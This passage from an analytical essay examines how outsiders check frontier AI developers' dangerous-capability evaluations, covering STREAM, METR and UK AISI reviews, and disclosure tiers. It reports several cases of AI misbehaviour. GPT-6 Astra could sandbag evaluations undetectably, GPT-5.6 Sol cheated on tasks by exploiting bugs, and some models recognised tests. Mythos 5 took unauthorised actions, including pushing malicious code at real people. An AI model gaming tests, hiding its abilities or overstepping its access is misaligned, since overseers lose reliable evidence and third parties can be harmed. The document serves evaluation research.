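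The format also affects comparisons with people. To show the value of a human baseline, Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. For the VCT, however, the experts had taken the harder format and Gemini the easier one, as a note under the chart explains, so the comparison favors the model. When people and models take different versions of a test and the report doesn't state this, a baseline can mislead readers as much as a missing one.

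### Reports from autumn 2026

Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed, and recommended that others repeat their comparison on newer models. Counting how many of the seven gaps have closed would require grading every test in the new reports, but some of the same problems remain.

The clearest gap is in falsification. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1 defines what counts as a notable result on individual tests, much as its Opus 4 report did. It gives no rule for combining the results to decide whether the model has reached CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for help with known weapons, or CB-2, its threshold for novel ones.

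Mowshowitz's question about the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2 concerned the same gap. He quotes evidence from the model's November report, including an exercise in which participants used the model on difficult scientific problems, one of them about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours available. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how original an idea was.

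Anthropic's conclusion that the model does not cross CB-2 is reasonable on this evidence. But readers don't know whether 30 working days, or a feasibility score of 6, would have changed it. Without that information, each new model can do slightly better than the last and still stay below the threshold.

Some reports are also unclear about which model version was tested. STREAM requires a report to label the version used in each test, and Anthropic's conflicting statements about which checkpoints it tested for Mythos 5.1 would probably fail to meet even the minimum requirement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI originally tested. The warning is helpful, but it does not identify which version produced a particular score.

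Anthropic is more open about its doubts. It held its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", according to the executive summary. In June it had called the same judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than for previous models, and said that a version without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. These statements probably meet at least the minimum for STREAM's criterion on notable uncertainties and disagreements, but full credit also requires the company to explain how it dealt with them.

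OpenAI includes a dated list of changes in its report, a useful practice that is not part of STREAM. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the earlier evaluation wrongly. If OpenAI had not disclosed the correction, anyone who failed to reproduce the original scores might have looked for the error in their own work.

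Companies outside this leading group are a bigger concern. Reed and colleagues left out some developers that had published either no report on their main models or one with too little about chemical and biological tests to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic its highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. It gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The index covers safety much more broadly than STREAM, so its grades can't show how these three would do on STREAM's individual criteria. But they suggest that the leading companies' reports are a poor guide to practice across the industry.

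### What version 1 leaves out

STREAM's first version does not cover the most serious finding in the Astra card. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. McCaslin and colleagues expect extending STREAM to cybersecurity to be relatively straightforward. Many of the existing items would carry over, including those on model versions, tools and the definition of success in long tasks.

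Human uplift studies are harder to cover. These measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it, and version 1 offers only preliminary advice on reporting them. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run such studies and found several difficult trade-offs:

- A study lasting a few days may miss skills that people would learn from a model over months.
- Participants must work with a harmless substitute for a dangerous organism, which may be easier or harder to produce.
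- Asking participants to complete a whole project is more realistic, but testing one step gives more detailed information about it.
- Written plans are cheaper to test than laboratory work, but many of those interviewed doubted that they were a good guide to what people could really do.

The developer's choices on these points may affect the result more than the number of participants does, so a useful report needs to explain them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes more specific criteria for these studies. It defines uplift as the improvement over what someone could achieve with other public tools, such as a search engine, and includes criteria for the quality of a model's instructions and how reliably different users succeed with them. The paper criticises earlier assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic for relying on expert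 judgement without control groups, though McCaslin and colleagues mention a controlled trial in Anthropic's Claude 4 report.

Uplift studies and expert exercises matter more as benchmarks become too easy for models. Mythos 5.1 scored far above the expert average on the VCT, so reporting that test in detail would do little to settle whether the model crosses CB-2. The evidence for that decision came largely from work with people, which version 1 mostly does not cover.

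STREAM also lacks a criterion on whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately did badly. This omission is now serious, though it may have seemed minor in August 2025. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that, when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. A developer could meet every STREAM criterion and still leave readers unsure whether the model had tried to do well.

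Governments have begun to publish broader advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose and document its data, measures and procedure. The advice applies to any risk, but it is too general to replace criteria that two graders can apply separately to the same report.

### Who checks, and what happens if something is missing

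Authors fill in the NeurIPS and PLOS ONE forms themselves, but outsiders can grade a report directly against STREAM, so a developer cannot get credit by ticking a box. McCaslin and colleagues also tried to make superficial answers harder by asking specific questions, such as what qualifications the writers of the answer key had, rather than only how the developer made the test.

Checking a report against these criteria takes a lot of work. Up to 18 criteria apply to each test and five to the report as a whole, so a report with six tests could require 113 judgements, ideally by two people. Developers have less to do, since McCaslin and colleagues found that many items need only a few sentences, and they supply a three-page template. A language model could probably find most of the relevant passages, leaving people to settle the doubtful cases.

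Even a careful grader can check only what the developer chose to write. Several criteria apply only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored one. If a team tried three sets of prompts and reported only the lowest score, the report might look complete, and a reader without access to the logs could not discover the omission. Outside testers can add information that a developer leaves out. SecureBio, for example, publishes its own assessment alongside a company's report where disclosure is appropriate, and corrects that assessment if it later finds errors.

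STREAM's main weakness compared with the NeurIPS checklist is that it has no means of enforcement. A developer that ignores STREAM risks only a poor grade from outsiders, and may already have released the model by the time they publish the grade. Reed and colleagues sent their findings to the companies before publication, which gave the safety teams a reason to look at the gaps but did not require them to fill any.

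If developers do respond, they will probably start with the easiest items, as authors did at PLOS ONE. They can add the number of questions or the experts' scores in a few minutes by checking the benchmark's original paper. Describing weak elicitation, or committing in advance to which results would delay a release, could work against their interests. A rise in the average STREAM grade would therefore be only modest evidence of better scrutiny, unless developers also improved on these harder items.

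STREAM suits dangerous capability evaluations better than the NeurIPS form does because it addresses reasons a score might be too low. It asks for the best score as well as the average, since a single dangerous answer may matter more than many harmless ones. It also recommends testing a model both with and without its safeguards, partly because removing them can damage the model. In two chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher. A developer that tested only the version without safeguards would have appeared cautious but underestimated the model.

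McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can satisfy every criterion and still not permit a rerun. Their example of good practice identifies an invented model's checkpoint to the second, but that doesn't help someone who cannot use the checkpoint. STREAM also requires only one sample question and a description of the marking, rather than the whole test and its answer key. An outsider with a perfect report on the VCT could judge whether the method was sensible and would know exactly what to request from Anthropic and SecureBio, but could not check the score.

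## Outside tests of closed frontier models

To check a score, an outsider needs access to the model behind it. Developers gave several outside testers some access in 2025 and 2026, but people use "external evaluation" for three different activities:

- rerunning the developer's own test on the same checkpoint and comparing the two scores
- running a different test on the same model
- reading the developer's documents and judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

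Only rerunning the same test can show whether a published score is right. Running a different test is closer to replication, because it can support or weaken the developer's claim about what the model can do. A document review examines the reasoning that leads from the scores to the conclusion.

Exact reruns seem to be very rare. No outsider in the cases below repeated a developer's dangerous capability test with the same questions, prompts and checkpoint and then published both scores. Vishwarupe and colleagues reached a similar view of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. They wrote that third-party reproducibility of the safety claims was "still structurally unavailable", although Anthropic had published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies had published their own evaluations. SecureBio came fairly close to a rerun when it gave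 o3 and o1 the Virology Capabilities Test, but it used a harder answer format than OpenAI had.

### New tests of the same model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. It had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

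The other tests simulate a whole attack. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems.

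Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, took these results as support for Anthropic's claim that the model is exceptionally good at finding security weaknesses. That is reasonable as a broad judgement, but AISI used its own tasks, so its 73% can't be used to check any number in Anthropic's report. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a higher limit would probably have led to higher scores.

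One advantage of AISI's approach over a rerun is that AISI gave the same tasks to models from several companies, so readers can compare the models directly. They could not do this with the companies' own virology scores.

The post does not identify the checkpoint that AISI tested. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tried a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview in May, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time if the two checkpoints were equally able (Fisher's exact test). The Cooling Tower result is more convincing because no model had finished it before. Someone who knew only the name "Mythos Preview" could not have told which set of results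 to expect.

The American and British government institutes also jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in late 2024, again using tests the institutes chose themselves.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

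When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. Even with this access, METR could not settle on a number, because the model often cheated. It exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task forbade, and METR had to decide how to count those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
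|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Two teams with identical transcripts could therefore have published estimates that differed by a factor of more than 20. METR did not regard any of the three estimates as robust. It still agreed that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, basing this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

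METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release in September, and used five tasks to examine whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR stated that it did not intend the work to verify claims about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. A tester's lack of objection after such a test does not confirm a threshold decision.

### Reviews of developers' documents

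Reviewing a document requires less access than testing a model, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting against the interests of the people they worked for. METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed with the conclusion.

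In May 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how staff used the model, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's sample size and framing.

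METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model and partly because no public reports since the release of Opus 4.6 showed that it had automated any key field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. A summary that recorded only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would omit the most useful part of the review.

By then the review was also partly out of date. METR notes in the updated version that neither the report nor the review applies to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced the month before.

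The clearest disagreement about a threshold came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The criticism is serious and relied on extensive non-public data, but it appeared almost four months after 15 July, when Anthropic had already released newer models.

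Other reviews draw on much less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. A reviewer who sees only the report can find gaps in its argument or conflicting statements, but not information it omits.

### What companies and laws promise

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, the policies that set out their thresholds and safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all 12 against 65 criteria, one of which is whether third parties replicate the company's capability evaluations:

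| Score for third-party replication | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic |
| 25% | OpenAI, Amazon |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI |
| 0% | Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia |

Even Anthropic and OpenAI left outside involvement to their own discretion. All 12 companies scored zero on another criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. These grades measure written promises, so a company may do more or less than its framework requires. Replication also makes up only about 0.75% of the overall grade, based on multiplying the published weights.

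Some promises have since become stronger. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that by April 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to giving outside reviewers private versions of its risk reports. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Employee-like access might well be enough to rerun an evaluation, but neither pledge guarantees that anyone will.

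The EU's AI Act is also vague on this point. Article 55 requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, under which they must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The Code's safety chapter also calls for qualified independent evaluators to test these models, unless the model is comparable to one the developer has already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and can't find one.

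California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework. Stelling and colleagues warn that it is unclear what counts as a violation. As passed in 2025, the law requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise how much outside evaluators were involved, though it could probably comply by reporting that none were. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires anyone to repeat the developer's own tests.

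A requirement to do so would also need precise claims to test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science, because companies make few structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. This objection is stronger for verdicts, such as Anthropic's on CB-2, than for single scores.

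### Models that recognise a test

An outsider who gets the same checkpoint, questions and settings may reproduce the published score. That score may still be a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere if the model can tell when it is being tested.

The earlier reproduction studies had no counterpart to this problem. Data leakage is the closest comparison because it also persists through every rerun, but researchers can find it by inspecting the code and data. To find out whether a model recognised a test, they need to examine its reasoning or internal workings, and a closed model's developer controls access to both.

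The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Vishwarupe and colleagues quote it, concludes that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct" and that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour in response. OpenAI has also reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

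Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affects what a model does. In its automated audits of behaviour, an investigator uses interpretability tools, which give partial readings of a model's internal state, to look for signs that the model is treating the situation as a test. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 6 means the readings connect that awareness to a concrete choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the results, or in which direction.

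That complaint is fair, because the percentage alone isn't enough to correct a score. Most of this evidence also concerns how models choose to behave, which matters less in a capability test if the model still does its best. The danger is that a model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly, as OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra could do when testers pushed it. An outsider who reran the test would then get the same misleadingly low score.

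### Replaying an incident

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to repeat an experiment on such a model. During one of AISI's cyber tests, some models took unauthorised action against real people who were not part of the test. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had given the models open internet access and turned off some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5 in nine of 43 runs. The most serious case was an attempt to get malicious code into a real software project, though AISI (2026) says no harm resulted.

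AISI could not responsibly repeat the test under the same conditions, so it built simulated replays. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before a key event, edited it and let the model continue. Another program, with no internet connection, made up the responses to whatever the model tried to do.

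This let them test an explanation for the incident, which they could not have done by simply rerunning it. Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters, so it might have stopped if it had known they were real. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it still attacked in every run they observed. Its false belief about the target therefore seems to be a poor explanation for the attack.

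The replays were less informative about whether newer models are safer. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the later Anthropic models also wrote in their reasoning much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they reliably act as intended), which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the drop is due to training and how much to test awareness.

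Comparing runs with and without remarks about being tested would help only partly, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A better experiment would vary how realistic the scenario seems and keep everything else the same. If a model behaved just as well when it had little reason to suspect a test, the case that better training explains its behaviour would be much stronger.

Suspicion can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in the real world. In 89% of the simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the responses it received were fabricated. Its attempts to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs are therefore hard to interpret. AISI left Astra out of its replays of the incident for the same reason.

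But researchers can't discard every run in which a model calls its surroundings fake, because Mythos 5 did so during the original incident and was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which seems sensible.

AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. This makes the tests safer but may also make them easier to recognise as tests, so testers will have to put more work into realistic simulations.

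Several groups can check what happened in the incident, even though none of them can repeat it. AISI and Anthropic each analysed the incident and shared findings, and a small number of researchers at both organisations could read the unredacted transcripts. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

### Repeating trials with people

Human uplift studies are hard to repeat for more ordinary reasons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), one of the most realistic of these studies, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory either with help from mid-2025 models or with only the internet. About 5% of those with a model completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

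So few people completed the tasks that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If 6.6% of novices can complete the tasks without a model, and a model doubles that rate, a trial needs about 640 novices, 320 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than four times as many as took part.

A second team could not reuse the original participants, because they have already practised the tasks. It would have to recruit and supervise new ones and give them laboratory space. Coding agents have made it much cheaper to rerun computer experiments, but they do little to reduce these costs.

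The models also go out of date. When the paper appeared in February 2026, developers had already released newer models, and they are now withdrawing some from mid-2025. A team that could fund a faithful rerun would learn more about models that few people still use. Testing current models would be more relevant to release decisions, but a different result would not show that Hong and colleagues had made a mistake, because both the model and the participants would have changed.

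Outsiders can still check parts of such a trial cheaply. They can repeat the statistical analysis if the researchers share anonymised results for each participant, and regrade the work if the researchers keep good records of it. For new models, an institute could keep one set of tasks and marking rules and recruit new participants at regular intervals, each time with a control group. These replications would differ from each other far less than studies that each developer designs for itself.

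### Dependence on the developer

Raff had far more success with papers whose authors answered his emails, but he could still attempt the others. With a closed model, outsiders can't run most of the tests that matter unless the developer cooperates, because they need permission to use an unreleased checkpoint or a version without safeguards.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 entries for model evaluations since 2023. METR marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers, all concerning OpenAI or Anthropic models. The other three, marked "no company involvement", concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose developers publish the weights.

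Cooperation from developers makes outside work more accurate. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol that METR could not have discovered by testing the model. Anthropic's comments on the review by Jurkovic and colleagues led to small corrections and some improvement in their methodology. But the developer can usually also influence what the public gets to read.

METR is unusually open about these arrangements. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes one, a pilot with four companies. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes another, a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

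| METR's work in 2026 | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions, raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Best internal models with raw reasoning, non-public information | No approval of the report, but companies could redact their information or leave the pilot silently |
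| Test of Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days through Anthropic's service | Anthropic could review and edit the text |
| Review of the misalignment section | Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| Study of AI research at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

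In the study of research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said, plausibly, that the information could help other developers make faster progress. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the supporting evidence on trust.

Companies can influence an outside evaluation without redacting the report. METR does not accept payment for evaluations, but it accepts access to models and free use of them, and its work depends on good relationships with the companies. METR acknowledges that these relationships affected the pilot. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite prominent comparisons between companies.

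These choices are understandable, and METR stands by its conclusions. But they could bias the findings towards low risk, because an evaluator that may want access to the next model has some reason to avoid a needlessly hostile report. Letting companies withdraw silently also creates a selection problem, because a company that expected a bad result could have left before readers knew it had taken part.

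METR's reviews in May and November show that this dependence does not prevent criticism. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators need to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. An evaluator with no equity can still need the developer's permission to do its work. METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

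## Checking evaluations whose materials must stay secret

When METR studied AI research at Anthropic, it saw far more evidence than it could publish. Outsiders who check a dangerous capability evaluation also can't publish everything they see, because releasing the questions, prompts and answers could help an attacker or spoil the test.

Many claims go unchecked because developers release too little. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 public claims by 12 developers and judged that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them from what the developers had released. But publishing a test of weapons knowledge in full may be a bad idea, in which case someone has to check the claim in private and tell the public what they found.

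### Misuse and contamination

The more obvious reason for secrecy is to prevent misuse. A correct, detailed answer about how to modify a virus could help someone do it, and so could a prompt that gets a model to give such an answer. The other reason is to prevent contamination, in which a model trains on a test's questions and answers.

The reason for secrecy determines who can see the materials. A tester has to keep dangerous details from the public to prevent misuse, but the developer's safety staff can usually see them. The tester also has to keep the answers from the developer to prevent contamination, since the developer trains the model.

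SecureBio takes precautions against both. It removes hazardous details from its public reports. It also withholds some questions from all outside organisations, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. Suppose a model gets 70% on 100 shared questions and 50% on 100 equally hard private ones. The gap is about three times its standard error, so the model has probably seen some of the shared questions.

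When SecureBio runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary scores, so the developer can't train the model on particular tasks. It also adds canary strings, unusual pieces of text that make leaked copies easier to find.

How far each reason applies depends on the material:

| Material | Could it help an attacker? | Would publishing it spoil the test? |
|---|---|---|
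| Questions | Sometimes, if they contain dangerous details | Yes, especially with the answer key |
| Model answers | Yes, if they are correct and detailed | Yes, because good answers can serve as an answer key |
| Elicitation methods | Yes, if they defeat safeguards or make the model more capable | Rarely |
| Overall scores | Rarely, unless they draw attention to a poorly protected model | No |
| Scores on each question | Rarely | Possibly, if a developer trains the model on the questions it failed |

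Even a developer with a good reason to hide its questions therefore has little reason to hide the score, the error bars or the number of questions. Testers could also publish harmless questions once they retire a test, because contamination no longer matters then, but dangerous information may stay dangerous for much longer.

Developers can also publish part of a question. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example about changing a characteristic of a pathogen, with the characteristic and the pathogen blacked out. The sample answer shows only that the model gave four steps totalling about 600 words, and the question is labelled as roughly average in difficulty. Readers learn what kind of task the model faced, but only someone with access to the full text can judge whether its answer would have worked.

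### Three levels of disclosure

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed a way for NeurIPS to handle this. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible, a pattern they call an "evidential inversion". Their rules would cover safety claims about models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. They would also cover smaller models if a paper reports a test for certain dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, even if the model scored low.

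Authors would submit a claim inventory, which lists each safety claim, the artefacts needed to check it and the level of disclosure they want. For each claim, they would also state the checkpoint they tested, the test conditions and what remains uncertain.

There are three levels, or tiers:

- **Public.** This is the default. Authors release everything that others need to rerun the test.
- **Controlled.** If publication would be dangerous, authors show the materials to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and publish a summary and their reasons for withholding the rest.
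- **Restricted.** If even confidential review is impossible, authors explain why and weaken the claim. They can mention the result as background, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

Reviewers could challenge the authors' choice of tier. Without that check, a company could call ordinary material dangerous to avoid publishing it.

The restricted tier limits what a NeurIPS paper can conclude, but the company could still release the model. It is sensible to bar restricted evidence from supporting claims of safety, because readers should not have to accept a risk based on evidence that no outsider has seen. But Vishwarupe and colleagues also bar it from supporting a claim that a model has crossed a threshold. This seems too strict, since a company that adds safeguards because of secret evidence is not asking the public to trust that its model is safe.

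They would introduce the system over three years. In the first year, NeurIPS would add five questions to its checklist, and ordinary reviewers would check that the inventories were complete and coherent. In the second, a panel of five to seven people would review at most five papers. In the third, accepted papers would carry a label reading "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim", and authors who broke the rules would face sanctions, including rejection.

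### One claim in each tier

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented model, Frontier-7B. Its developer tests it on 2,400 private prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and claims that it does not exceed a threshold for "medium uplift". The claim would have a different standing in each tier:

| Tier | Who could examine the prompts | What the paper could conclude |
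|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The model does not exceed the threshold on this test |
| Controlled | The panel or approved auditors | The same, with the panel's reservations |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | The company ran a test, but the result can't establish that the model is under the threshold |

In the example, the developer chooses controlled disclosure. The panel receives the prompts, the marking rules, the score on each prompt, the reasoning behind the threshold and instructions for using the exact checkpoint. The public gets a short summary and the panel's statement, which finds the claim adequately supported "within the stated scope" and lists three reservations:

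- The model that marked the answers disagreed with most human markers on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the authors did not allow for this when they compared the result with the threshold.
- The authors did not test the model with agent software.
- Nobody checked whether the model's behaviour changed because it recognised the test.

Eight percent of 2,400 prompts is about 190 answers. If all the errors went in the same direction, correcting them would move the score by eight percentage points. The example includes no score or numerical threshold, so readers can't tell whether that would change the verdict.

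The missing agent software is a bigger concern. The authors gave the model no worked examples and no tools, which is weak elicitation for a claim about what an attacker could achieve. The panel asks them to state this limitation, but a reader who sees only the label "Confidentially Reviewed" might assume the panel had endorsed a broader claim. A better panel would ask them to narrow the claim itself to "the model did not exceed the threshold when used without tools".

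The same invented paper makes a public claim that training raised the model's refusal rate on a published set of harmful prompts from 71% to 94%. (The inventory mistakenly calls this a reduction.) It also makes a restricted claim that 90 days of monitoring suggested no escalation in incidents. Dividing a paper this way is one of the proposal's best features, because one dangerous set of prompts is then no reason to withhold everything else.

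### Who sees what

Other schemes also let outsiders check material that the public can't see:

| Scheme | Who sees the withheld material | What the public learns | If no outsider sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | An independent organisation, such as a government AI institute | The rest of the report and the organisation's statement | The report gets a lower grade |
| ACM badges | The conference's artefact reviewers | Which badges the paper earned | The paper gets no badge for evaluated artefacts |
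| Frontier Model Forum | Trusted experts or, for the most sensitive material, a few organisations that need it | General methods, main results and limitations | No penalty |
| NeurIPS proposal | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A summary, a label and the panel's statement | The claim can't justify a release |

Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for leaving out sensitive details if it confirms that it gave them to an independent organisation, which then provides a statement for the report. McCaslin and colleagues call this statement an attestation. Its value depends on what the organisation did before signing. To vouch for a developer's elicitation, for example, the organisation could read the prompts, or it could try to write better ones. STREAM does not specify which, so the attestation should describe what the organisation did.

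ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) lets authors earn a badge for evaluated artefacts while keeping their materials private, as long as reviewers can see them. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite this as a model for their labels. But the ACM rules also let authors leave out proprietary components if they explain how to obtain them, so a developer could perhaps earn the badge for its test software without letting reviewers use the model. Angermeir's team also found that the badges did not reliably indicate working materials.

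ACM's separate badge for results is a more useful model. It allows the numbers to differ as long as the paper's main claims still hold. This suits a threshold test, since scores of 52% and 55% may support the same conclusion. The NeurIPS proposal has only one label for confidential review, so readers could not tell from it whether the panel had read the files or rerun the test. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences that follows ACM's scheme, warns that validating results may take more time than its reviewers have.

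*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, thinks companies should publish. The public tier includes the type of test, the main results and an example question, with hazardous details removed. Full descriptions of the threat and details of how testers enhanced the model go only to trusted experts. Private test questions and specific weaknesses in a model's defences are more restricted still, although the Forum suggests that developers could share a weakness more widely once they have fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

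Under these tiers, the public might learn that a model did badly on a biology test but not how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted elicitation details to be public. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation or a general description of the methods. Either would help, but 500 hours with poor prompts may reveal less about what a model can do than 50 hours with good ones.

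The Forum also reports a persuasive argument for more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the model can't help an attacker, its answers should contain little worth hiding, and outsiders have more reason to check a claim of safety. Some secrecy may still be necessary, because the questions could contain dangerous information and the prompts might work on a stronger model.

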